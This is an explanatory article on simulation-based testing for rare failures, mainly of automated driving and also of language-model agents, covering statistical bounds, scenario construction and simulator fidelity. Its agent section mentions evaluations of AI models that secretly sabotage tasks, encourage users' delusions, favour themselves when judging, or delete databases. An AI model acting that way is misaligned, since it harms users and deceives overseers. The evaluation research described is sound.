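# Simulation-Based Testing for Rare Failures of AI Systems

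## Why rare failures are tested in simulation

Simulation-based testing means running an AI system in artificial situations, rather than on real roads or with real users, to find out how it fails. Testers use it for failures that are serious and rare, such as a driving system killing a pedestrian or a coding agent deleting a customer's database. Most of the methods come from automated driving, and before that from structural engineering and aviation, where engineers have long had to certify the safety of systems that almost never fail. Developers of language models and of agents (language models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line) have since adopted many of these methods.

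The obvious alternative to simulation is to run the system in the real world and count its failures. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculates how much driving this would take for cars. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 people for every 100 million miles. At that rate, a single car driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would be involved in one death about every 420 years.

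### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials in a row all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has just watched n clean trials wants to know how large p could be before such a clean run becomes implausible. By the usual convention "implausible" means a chance below 5%, so the limit is the p for which

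(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0, and because ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is 1% after 300 clean trials and 0.1% after 3,000, though the true rate may be zero or just below the bound. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system in which language models translate ordinary prose into a formal modelling language for engineers. All 604 test cases ended without an error. The exact calculation, like 3/604, gives an upper bound of about 0.5%, so the system could still fail about once in 200 cases.

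Testers can easily break the conditions of the derivation. Conversations that all start from the same handful of prompts are not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of independent conversations. The tester must also fix n in advance. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time, and a tester who wants 300 clean runs in a row restarts the count after every failure without fixing anything. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of success, but a tester who keeps trying will eventually succeed, so the resulting 1% "bound" is meaningless. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which applies the rule to conversations with a language-model agent, adds that the count must restart whenever the mix of incoming tasks changes. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs a bound that stays valid however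 often testers check the data. This bound is on a related quantity, the probability that the next run shows a kind of failure not seen so far.

For human drivers, p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so 3/p is about 275 million miles. A fleet of autonomous cars would have to drive that far without a death before its developer could say, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimate that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

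And this is the favourable case. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would expect three deaths in 275 million miles, so only one such fleet in twenty would come through clean. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance. A realistic test therefore has to count failures, and counting is expensive because the relative error of a count shrinks only with its square root. To pin a rate down to within 20%, at 95% confidence, one needs (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 events. Ninety-six deaths at the human rate take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. The same report gives the figures for more common failures:

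| Failure | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to show parity | Miles needed to estimate the rate to within 20% | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A larger fleet would reduce the number of years proportionally, but the miles required would stay the same. Road testing is practical for common failures. As the bottom row shows, 100 cars could demonstrate parity on reported crashes in about a month. It becomes impractical when the failures are rare.

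If a language model fails in one conversation out of a million, a developer needs 3 million conversations without a failure to show that the rate is no higher than that, and about 96 million conversations to estimate it to within 20%. A developer who runs 10,000 test conversations has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, and may then claim that the failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate. If the public holds ten million conversations a day with the model, about ten will fail each day.

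Test conversations cost less than test miles and can run in parallel, so running 3 million of them could be feasible. But a person or an automatic grader has to judge whether each one is a failure. A grader that raises a false alarm once in a thousand conversations would produce about 3,000 false alarms alongside roughly three real failures.

### What a failure rate refers to

A system's failure rate depends at least as much on factors outside the software as on the software itself, though the calculations so far have treated it as a property of the software alone. Keeping these factors separate requires a few terms.

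The system under test is the driving software, language model or agent whose failures the tester is looking for. The simulator is everything artificial around it, such as the road, sensors and traffic, or simulated users, tools and files. A scenario is a specified situation that the tester puts the system in, such as a wet junction with a cyclist approaching from the left, or a request to tidy up a server, along with the server's files. Usage of "scenario" varies. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call the car's starting state plus the movements of everything around it a "test case", and use "scenario" for the course of events that follows.

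The operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, uses) in which the developer intends the system to operate. If the developer has excluded snow, a crash in snow is not evidence against a claim about how the car performs on dry roads, though it may be good evidence that the car needs to detect snow reliably.

The exposure distribution describes how often each scenario occurs in real use. With it, one can define the failure rate: the probability of a specified failure per unit of use, such as a mile, a conversation or a task, under a stated exposure distribution. Written out, it is a sum over scenarios,

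failure rate = Σ (share of use that falls in the scenario) × (probability that the system fails there).

A failure rate has no definite meaning without its exposure distribution, which is how often the system meets each kind of task. For example, suppose an agent receives 999 ordinary tasks for every task that gives it write access to a live database. It fails on one ordinary task in ten million and on one database task in a thousand. Its failure rate is 0.999 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.001 × 10⁻³, or about 1.1 per million tasks, and nearly all of that comes from the database tasks. If customers send twice as many database tasks, the rate rises to about 2.1 per million even though the software is unchanged.

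The choice of failure and unit also matters. The table above lists three failure rates for the same human drivers, and the largest is more than 170 times the smallest. In aviation, flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight makes more sense than a rate per hour. For an agent whose risky moment comes once per task, when it commits its changes, a rate per task is probably better than a rate per message.

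### Why a new version weakens the old evidence

A clean record is direct evidence only about the software version that produced it. Suppose the 100 cars do drive their 275 million miles without a death over 12.5 years, and the developer ships new software every three months. Each of the 50 versions then drives 5.5 million miles. Taken alone, the current version's miles support an upper bound of about 55 deaths per 100 million miles, some 50 times the human rate.

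It is risky to count miles driven by earlier versions as evidence for the current one on the assumption that each version improves on the last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much harm the new fault does. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. They accept that a history of small changes can build trust, provided that the parts interact in simple ways that the engineers understand well. A neural network can hardly meet that condition, because retraining can change every weight at once. The older miles therefore keep some value as evidence, but how much is a matter of judgement.

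The general argument about the limits of testing also dates from 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a typical flight-control requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. They found that a test long enough to expect a single failure would take about 10¹⁰ hours, which is over a million years on one copy of the system or 114 years on 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They showed that an observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for t hours without failure should give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failure. They also considered development methods, track records and formal proofs as additional evidence, and concluded that these help, but not by the several orders of magnitude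 required.

Computing has become far cheaper since then. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible. In their view, the doubt had shifted to whether one can trust the artificial test environment and the judge that decides between pass and fail.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

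Testers use simulation to search for failures and to estimate the failure rate. In a search, they steer the choice of scenarios towards those where the system breaks. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) calls the search for any failing case "falsification" and distinguishes it from estimating the probability of failure. It places a third task, finding the most likely failure, between the two.

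Search is better than plain sampling for repairing a system. A developer who wants to fix a braking fault needs an example of it, and sampling from ordinary traffic might take millions of miles to produce one. But a search need not return failures in proportion to how often they occur. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) object in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that this kind of search, called falsification, often finds exotic, hostile traffic situations that are physically possible but extremely unlikely on a road. A search may also find the same failure repeatedly, which *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes as a tendency of the whole approach.

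Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur both produce a count of failures over a number of runs, so the results are easy to confuse. Suppose a tester has a program rewrite the prompts that came closest to causing a failure, and 400 of 10,000 simulated conversations end badly. That 4% depends on the search as much as on the model, since a better search on the same model might have reached 20%, so it should not be reported as the model's failure rate. All 400 failures may also come from variants of one request that real users make once in 50 million conversations. Even if the model fails every time it gets that request, this adds only 1 in 50 million to the real failure rate.

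The opposite and more dangerous mistake is to apply the rule of three to a search that found no failures in 10,000 runs and report an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. The rule holds only for trials drawn from the exposure distribution, and the search's runs were not. They may all have covered a harmless set of scenarios and missed a common failure elsewhere.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) gives a reason to skip search and estimate the failure probability directly: a good estimation method also finds failures and can identify the most likely one. The usual method is importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and weights each result down by the same factor. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used an adaptive form of it in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*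 to estimate a driving system's accident probability on a simulated highway 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling could. However, estimation requires a usable exposure distribution. Researchers can learn one for highway traffic from recordings of human drivers. Nobody has one for a new agent whose customers haven't decided what to use it for, but a tester can still start searching for its failures.

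### The order of the work

A full test programme, for a car or for a language model, goes through these steps:

1. Build the set of scenarios, with an estimate of how often each one occurs.
2. Build the simulator and check its fidelity, that is, how closely the system's behaviour in it matches its behaviour in the same situation in reality.
3. Replay situations recorded from people or from an earlier version, with the new version in control.
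4. Search for failures, to learn what kinds exist.
5. Estimate how often they would happen under the exposure distribution.
6. Filter out results that come from defects in the simulator or errors of the grader, and separate the crashes that no competent driver could have avoided.
7. Send people the cases that automatic judges cannot settle, along with a sample of those they appear to have settled.
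8. State the claim: which failure, at what rate, with what confidence, for which version and which operational design domain. In safety-critical industries this usually goes into a safety case, a structured argument with its evidence attached.
9. After release, compare the claim with what actually happens, and put the surprises back into the set of scenarios.

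## Building the set of scenarios

Before running a simulation, a tester has to decide which situations to put the system in and estimate how often each occurs in real use. For driving, the situations come from recorded traffic, experts' lists, crash reports and, more recently, generative models, and each source is incomplete. The running example is the cut-in, in which a car moves from the next lane into the gap ahead of the system under test.

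### From words to a runnable case

Engineers use words to discuss a scenario such as a cut-in, but a simulator needs numbers. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposes three levels of description to connect the two. A functional scenario is a sentence in an agreed vocabulary. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and their ranges. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, so that a simulator can run it and a colleague can repeat it.

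| Level | The cut-in at this level |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a car changes lanes and ends up directly ahead of the system under test. |
| Logical | Gap: 0 to 120 m. Own speed: 0 to 50 m/s. Other car's speed: 0 to 2 times own speed. |
| Concrete | Gap: 20 m. Own speed: 30 m/s (108 km/h). Other car's speed: 24 m/s, a difference of 6 m/s. |

In the concrete case the gap closes at 6 metres a second, so the cars touch after 3.3 seconds if nobody brakes.

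PEGASUS, a German research project on how to approve automated driving, organised its tests around these levels. *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (2018) describes how engineers give each parameter of a logical scenario a distribution, and the test tools draw concrete scenarios from these distributions. Ordinary cases run in simulation and critical ones on a test track. The international standard ISO 34502, *Road vehicles* (2022), gives guidance on this kind of scenario-based evaluation, but it covers only limited-access highways and excludes misuse and cybersecurity.

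The choice of parameters limits what the tests can find. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) describes a cut-in by two numbers, the gap and how fast it is changing. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) uses the three parameters in the table above and assumes that the other car keeps a constant speed. A driver who cuts in and then brakes hard is arguably more dangerous, but its tests can't include that driver, however many concrete cases the tester draws.

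### Fitting the exposure distribution to recorded traffic

Recorded traffic provides the situations and their frequencies. De Gelder and Op den Camp had 20 drivers each drive an instrumented car around a 50 km route six times. The resulting 63 hours of data contained 297 cut-ins, or 4.7 an hour. Turning these records into an exposure distribution requires fitting a curve to the gaps and speeds.

The researchers tried two methods. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on each recorded cut-in and adds the curves up. The result follows the data where records are plentiful, but beyond the most extreme record it is only the outer edge of a bell curve, a shape the researchers chose because it made the calculation feasible. The second method, from extreme value theory, keeps only the most extreme tenth of the records, here about 30 cut-ins, and fits a curve to them of a type that the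 tails of most distributions are known to approach.

With each method they calculated how slow the other car can be, relative to the system's own speed, before such cut-ins become rarer than a chosen threshold:

| Threshold | Lowest speed ratio, kernel method | Lowest speed ratio, extreme-value method | Records to be expected beyond the threshold in 63 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 hours | 0.70 | 0.81 | 6.3 |
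| Once in 100 hours | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.6 |

The two methods are not strictly comparable, because the kernel range also limits the gap. But the last column shows the main difficulty. At the once-in-100-hours level, the data should contain less than one relevant record, so the estimate depends largely on which method is used.

The difference matters for safety. To avoid a crash, a driver with reaction time t who can brake at rate a needs a gap of at least

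t × Δv + Δv²/(2a),

where Δv is the speed difference. De Gelder and Op den Camp's model of an attentive driver has a mean reaction time of 0.92 seconds and brakes at up to 6 m/s². At 30 m/s, a speed ratio of 0.42 means a difference of 17.4 m/s, for which this driver needs 41 metres. A ratio of 0.10 means 27 m/s and 86 metres. A tester who relies on the extreme-value fit would therefore leave out a group of severe cut-ins that a tester who relies on the kernel fit would include.

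De Gelder and Op den Camp estimate that the hours of data needed are roughly one divided by the threshold. A cut-in that happens once in a million hours therefore needs about a million hours of recordings. This brings back much of the problem that simulation was supposed to solve, although recordings of human traffic remain usable when the developer changes the software.

Larger collections help, but even they contain few of the rarest events. *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario* (2016) uses data from 98 cars that covered over 2 million miles in three years and recorded 403,581 lane changes. The gap was closing in 173,692 of these, and the paper compares 17 standard distributions to find the ones that fit best. A closing cut-in that happens once in 100,000 would appear about twice in this collection.

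A later experiment shows how much the fit can change the final failure rate. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, took 2,916 cut-ins from recordings of German motorways and described each by four parameters. They fitted one distribution with the kernel method and another with a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns to reshape a simple bell curve into the distribution of the data. With the same simulated driver, the estimated collision probability was about 40 times higher with the kernel method than with the normalizing flow.

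The flow fitted the held-out records better overall, but no better on the extreme ones, where the crashes happen. The researchers had no true value to compare against, so they could not say which estimate was closer. Running more simulations would not have helped much, because random error from the simulation runs contributed little to the spread of the results. Both estimates fell as the researchers added records. The reason is known for the kernel method, which uses wider bell curves when it has little data and so puts more probability in the tail.

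Recordings also represent only the conditions in which they were made. All 63 hours were recorded in daylight and good weather. If the operational design domain includes night driving or rain, these frequencies need a separate justification.

### Expert lists and crash records

Lists written by experts can include dangerous situations that haven't turned up in recordings. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, tests each car on templates such as an adult crossing the road or a car braking ahead, and varies a few numbers within each. Every car faces the same tests, so buyers can compare cars. However, the lists are static and don't target the weaknesses of a particular system, as *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) points out. The template for a car braking ahead varies only the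 speeds of the two cars, so it can't show whether roadworks make a crash more likely.

Parashar and Fan (June 2026) build scenarios from crashes. They start with 2,295 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, collected by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. They drop the reports whose written account is blacked out, which leaves 1,911. Of these, they keep only the 235 in which both vehicles were going straight, turning left or turning right, because their simulator reproduces these movements easily. This step would probably have excluded a typical cut-in, since it involves a lane change.

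Next they sort the 235 crashes by road type, the movement of each vehicle and whether there were roadworks. Their scheme allows 25 combinations, or templates, of which 14 occur in the data. An algorithm groups the crashes into 20 clusters, using both the template and the wording of the account, and a language model produces one scenario per cluster in three steps:

1. It rewrites the account, removing details such as the date and changing whatever the simulator can't reproduce.
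2. It converts the new account into settings for the simulator, such as the type of junction, the speeds and the starting distances.
3. After a first run, it adjusts the settings to bring the vehicles closer together.

Of the 20 scenarios, 17 matched their template completely. Four produced a collision on the first run, and the adjustment step narrowed the smallest gap in 14 of the other 16. The system under test, a simple rule-based driver, often ran into traffic cones at roadworks and braked too early for crossing traffic. These failures show that the method can expose faults, but a modern driving system would be a much harder test of it.

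The scenarios built from failure records also don't always depict real crashes. Many reports describe another driver rear-ending the automated car, which reveals little about the automated car's driving, so the language model replaces these with a different plausible crash. In one cluster, the reports contained no useful details, and the model invented an account.

Crash records also contain no information about the times when the same situation ended safely, and better processing can't add it. In 104 of the 235 crashes, both vehicles were going straight through a junction without roadworks. This may be because the situation is dangerous or because it is common. A tester can take scenarios from crash records, but needs another source for the exposure distribution.

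### Generated scenes

Generative models can produce situations that appear in neither recordings nor crash reports. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, built one such model (*The Waymo World Model*, February 2026). Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments and was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo's version generates both camera images and the output of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

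Engineers can control Waymo's model in three ways. They can change the car's driving, to see what would have happened if it had not yielded. They can change the layout, including traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. And they can describe a change, such as snow or nightfall, in words. A tester could use the layout control to make a car cut in at 20 metres, then use the language control to repeat the scene in fog. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with furniture floating in it. The company also says the model can turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with lidar, and that, unlike methods that only reconstruct a recorded scene, it stays realistic when the simulated car leaves the recorded route.

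These are all Waymo's claims, and its post supports them with demonstrations but gives no measurements comparing the driving system's behaviour in generated scenes with its behaviour on the road. No independent evaluation appears to have been published, and Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) attributes the claims to the company. Even if the scenes are as realistic as Waymo says, they don't show how often such events happen on the road, and a tester can infer very little about how often a taxi will meet an elephant from how often elephants appear in videos.

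### Scenarios for language models and agents

For a language model, the equivalent of traffic is the user and, if the model is an agent, the tools it uses. Developers can take scenarios from users' recorded conversations with an earlier version of the model or write them by hand. Hand-written sets are usually small. SHADE-Arena, which tests whether agents can secretly sabotage a task, has 17 environments, and DarkBench has 110 prompts on whether models favour their own company's products.

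Increasingly, another language model writes the scenarios. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present a tool for this from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The tester starts with a "seed", a file that contains a description of one behaviour, any example conversations, and settings such as the number of turns. One of their test behaviours is "delusional sycophancy", in which a model encourages a user's delusions instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. Bloom turns the seed into results in four stages:

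1. **Understanding.** A language model reads the seed and writes a detailed account of the behaviour and how it comes about.
2. **Ideation.** It writes scenarios intended to bring the behaviour out. For example, a user might believe that he can communicate telepathically with his pet. Each scenario specifies the situation, the simulated user, the instructions given to the model under test and the tools available.
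3. **Rollout.** It plays the user, and any tools, in a conversation with the model under test. It adapts to the answers and continues until the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
4. **Judgment.** A grader scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

The seed roughly corresponds to a functional scenario with some settings attached, and each finished script corresponds to a concrete scenario. There is no real logical level in between. The gap in a cut-in can be 20 or 21 metres, but a delusion about a pet has no such scale, so a tester has no parameters to fit a distribution to.

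The tools are simulated, as are the users. If an agent deletes a database in a Bloom scenario, a language model writes the reply that a database might have sent, and no data disappears. This makes it easy to set up a new environment, such as an airline's booking system. However, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, simulated tools can't capture behaviour that depends on actual consequences. The simulated files may also differ when the agent lists them a second time.

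### What Bloom's frequencies refer to

Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Anthropic's announcement of Bloom gives rates for 16 models, each tested on three sets of 100 conversations per behaviour. For delusional sycophancy, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.88 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.00. Claude models had the lowest rates overall, but a Claude model also wrote the scenarios, played the users and graded the conversations, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with another company's model in those roles.

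The rate of 0.88 comes from scenarios that another model designed to make the model encourage delusions, in conversations where the simulated user keeps trying. It doesn't measure how often the model encourages delusions in real conversations, even those with deluded users. Estimating the real failure rate would also require knowing how often conversations involve a delusion of this kind, which nobody has measured. If one in 10,000 did, and Bloom's scenarios were typical of those conversations, the rate would be 0.88 × 10⁻⁴, or 88 per million conversations. But Bloom's scenarios are probably not typical, because Bloom selects for ones that are likely to produce the behaviour.

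The rate also depends on which model runs the test. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. In another experiment, they used the same scenarios but changed the model that played the user. The system under test had instructions to become more and more peppy. With GPT-5 as the user, its average score was only about 1 point above that of an unmodified model, compared with about 6 points with the other models. They therefore advise quoting a Bloom result only together with its seed.

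Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves. Gupta and colleagues gave models ten quirks through hidden instructions, and Bloom distinguished the altered model from the original in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the original promoted itself about as much as the altered model. In a test of whether four Claude models favour themselves when judging, Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate under nearly all settings, but the order of the other three depended on how much the evaluating model reasoned.

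Counting conversations can also overstate the amount of evidence. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a set of 50 conversations consists of ten distinct scenarios and four variations of each. These are not 50 independent trials, so if all of them are clean, the rule of three would give too low an upper bound on the failure rate, even for Bloom's own scenarios.

### What coverage can mean

Testers have no agreed way to measure coverage, which is how much of the possible range of situations a set of scenarios includes. For *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues asked practitioners at a carmaker for the open questions in testing automated driving. Six of the twelve questions concerned completeness, including which coverage metrics to use and how to deal with an infinite number of scenarios. The researchers then searched for work on how to argue that testing is complete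 for end-to-end systems, in which a neural network handles everything from sensor input to driving. They found 159 papers and judged only one relevant enough to include.

The simplest measure is the share of listed categories that the tests include. Parashar and Fan's 20 clusters include 11 templates, which is 79% of the 14 in their crash data but 44% of the 25 that their scheme allows. Both figures exclude the lane changes that the researchers had filtered out.

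Within a category, testers can try to cover the parameter values. With ten values for each of its three parameters, the cut-in has 1,000 concrete cases, which a simulator can easily run. But a full description of a street scene, with every road user, the weather, the lighting and the road surface, has hundreds of parameters. Even a hundred features that are each either present or absent give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Running them all at a million simulations a second would take about 40 million billion years.

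Testers cannot try every combination of settings, so they use a weaker standard, such as trying every pair of settings together. For a hundred yes-or-no features, ten well-chosen cases can cover every pair. The tester can then report 100% pairwise coverage, but ten cases necessarily miss some combinations of three, and a crash may happen only when it is dark, the road is wet and a cyclist has no lights.

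For a failure rate, the most relevant measure is the share of real use that falls within the tested range. De Gelder and Op den Camp's kernel range for the once-in-10-hours threshold contains 98% of cut-ins, but a fleet that drives a million hours would still encounter about 100,000 cut-ins outside it. Uncertainty in the tail of the fitted distribution also makes this share uncertain.

The number of simulated miles does not measure coverage. Waymo says its system has driven billions of miles in simulation, but a simulated mile adds coverage only if it contains something new. If the simulated drivers never brake after cutting in, a billion miles will never include that behavior. If the fitted distribution makes severe cut-ins 40 times too rare, a billion simulated miles will contain only as many of them as 25 million real miles.

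For language models, coverage is even harder to define, because conversations have no natural set of parameters. Bloom grades each set of scenarios for diversity, but a diverse set can still leave out the request that would make an agent delete a database.

These measures all compare the tests with a list or range that somebody has written down. Menzel and colleagues think that a complete set of requirements is impossible for the higher levels of automation. Generative models make it easier to produce a situation, but someone still has to think of it first, as an engineer did with the elephant. Bloom tests for a behaviour that the researcher has already named, and Anthropic offers a separate tool, Petri, for more open-ended exploration. A situation that nobody has described is missing both from the tests and from the total they are compared with, so coverage can reach 100% without it.

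## Checking that the simulator can be trusted

Test results are only as accurate as the simulator that produced them. A simulator can match reality well for braking on dry asphalt and badly for braking on ice, so testers have to check it separately for each use.

### What can be wrong in a driving simulator

Vehicle dynamics is the part of the simulator that calculates how the car moves when the software steers or brakes. Simpler simulators often use a bicycle model, which treats the two wheels on each axle as one and, in its simplest form, ignores tyre slip. A simulated car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s stops in v²/(2a) = 75 metres. If the real car can brake at only 5 m/s² on a damp road, it needs 90 metres.

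A simulator's sensor layer produces the camera images and lidar readings that the driving software uses to detect what is around the car. Many simpler simulators leave this layer out and give the software the true position of every car and pedestrian, so they can't reproduce a crash in which the software fails to detect someone.

A driving simulator has to model how other road users behave. If simulated drivers always brake to make room, the tests will miss the faults of a system that merges too aggressively. If they follow a fixed path and never react, some simulated crashes will be ones a real driver would have prevented.

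On the road, traffic keeps moving while the car's computer processes an image, but a simulator can pause the traffic until the software has finished. This removes a delay that is easy to overlook but matters, because a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 9 metres in 0.3 seconds.

Testers should check these layers separately, because their errors can cancel out. Suppose the simulated brakes slow the car at 6 m/s² and the real ones at 5 m/s², but the simulated sensors detect an obstacle half a second later than the real ones. At 30 m/s, the simulated car covers 15 metres before it brakes and 75 metres while braking, for a total of 90 metres, the same as the real car. At 40 m/s, however, the simulated car stops in 153 metres and the real one needs 160.

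### Comparing simulation with reality

The basic check is to run the same cases in reality and in simulation. For the cut-in, with invented numbers, it could go like this:

1. **Run matched cases.** On a test track, a second car cuts in ahead of the system under test 40 times, at various gaps and speeds. The tester measures each cut-in and enters the measured values into the simulator. If the driver aimed for a gap of 20 metres but left 21.3, the simulated gap should be 21.3.
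2. **Choose the quantity to compare.** "Crash or no crash" is too coarse, because nearly all 40 cases will end safely in both. The smallest gap between the cars is more informative. The moment of first detection and the braking over time help to locate a faulty layer.
3. **Set a tolerance.** The tester does this before seeing the results, and derives it from the claim the tests have to support. Here, 95% of simulated gaps must be within 1 metre of the real ones.
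4. **State the region.** The 40 cases covered gaps of 15 to 60 metres and speed differences of up to 10 m/s, on a dry road in daylight. The comparison supports nothing outside those limits.

Suppose the smallest gap is on average 0.4 metres wider in simulation than on the track, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 12% exceed the 1-metre tolerance, so the simulator fails the check. The tester could subtract 0.4 metres from every simulated gap, which would bring about 95% of the errors within the tolerance. The tester would then need new track runs to confirm the correction.

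### Why a match on ordinary driving does not carry over to crashes

A simulated tyre with too much grip behaves just like a real one in ordinary traffic, where cars brake gently. The error appears only when the car brakes as hard as it can. The other layers have the same problem, because recordings of normal driving contain few pedestrians a metre from the bumper and few drivers who have just realised they are about to crash.

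Failure rates are also far more sensitive to small errors than averages are. Suppose 1 simulated cut-in in 10,000 ends in a collision, and 1 in 1,000 ends with a gap of less than 0.4 metres, collisions included. If the simulator overstates every gap by 0.4 metres, every cut-in in the second group would be a collision on the road, and the true collision rate is ten times the simulated one. A tester comparing ordinary following distances of 50 metres would hardly notice this error.

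Tests on a track with soft dummies of cars and pedestrians can extend the simulator checks to emergency braking and near misses. But they don't show how real drivers and pedestrians react in an emergency, so the simulator's model of those reactions rests on weaker evidence.

### Simulators that give different results

Comparing two simulators takes fewer resources than comparing a simulator with road tests. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. It tested two driving systems that university teams also use on real research vehicles: Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and FrenetiX, which plans a car's path. For Autoware Mini, the detailed simulator generated lidar data and used realistic physics, while the simple one supplied true positions and used a bicycle model of the car's motion. The simple simulators ran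 1.8 to 4 times faster than the detailed ones.

The simpler and more detailed simulators produced the same result, failure or no failure, in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. In most of these matching scenarios, neither simulator produced a failure. Only 1.7% of all scenarios ended in failure in both simulators, which is about 4% to 7% of those that ended in failure in at least one. Overall agreement is a poor measure when failures are uncommon, because two simulators that each independently produced failures in a random 10% of scenarios would agree 82% of the time.

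It is unclear which kind of disagreement was more common. According to the main text, the simpler simulators missed failures more often than they raised false alarms, but the precision and recall figures in a footnote imply the opposite. The experiment also uses the detailed simulator as its reference, which could differ from what happens on a real road.

A single simulator can also give different outcomes for the same test, often because of timing. If the simulator and the driving software run as separate programs, a busy computer may deliver an image slightly late, and the car then brakes later than in an earlier run. The simulator's time step matters too. Sorokin and colleagues ran one detailed simulator in steps of 0.15 seconds, in which a car at 10 m/s moves 1.5 metres. Their pedestrian test counts a failure when the moving car comes within 1 metre. If a tester checks the distance only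 once per step, the car may be closest to the pedestrian between two checks, and a small shift in timing can change the test result.

Repeating the test exposes this instability. If a scenario ends in a crash in 30% of runs, a tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of recording a pass. Five runs will still all pass about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Language models normally vary their answers, so a tester working with one also has to separate the model's variation from the simulator's, for example by sending the same recorded commands to the simulated tools several times.

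### Combining cheap and detailed simulators

SimFusion uses the detailed simulator only where it is likely to change the test result. The tester first runs a sample of scenarios in both the detailed simulator and a faster, less detailed one, then trains a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether their results will agree. A search program then generates new scenarios and steers them towards failures. If the classifier's score for agreement is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the faster simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one.

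Sorokin and colleagues compared this with using either simulator alone, and with a surrogate, a model trained to predict how close a scenario comes to failure so that the tester can skip some simulations. The table gives the average number of failures per search, over six searches, that the detailed simulator confirmed:

| Scenario and search time | Cheap only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
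|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in, 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change, 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

In the cut-in scenario, about 612 tests per search in the less detailed simulator produced no confirmed failures, while 320 tests in the detailed one produced 129. A tester with only the less detailed simulator could have run it for weeks and learned little about cut-ins.

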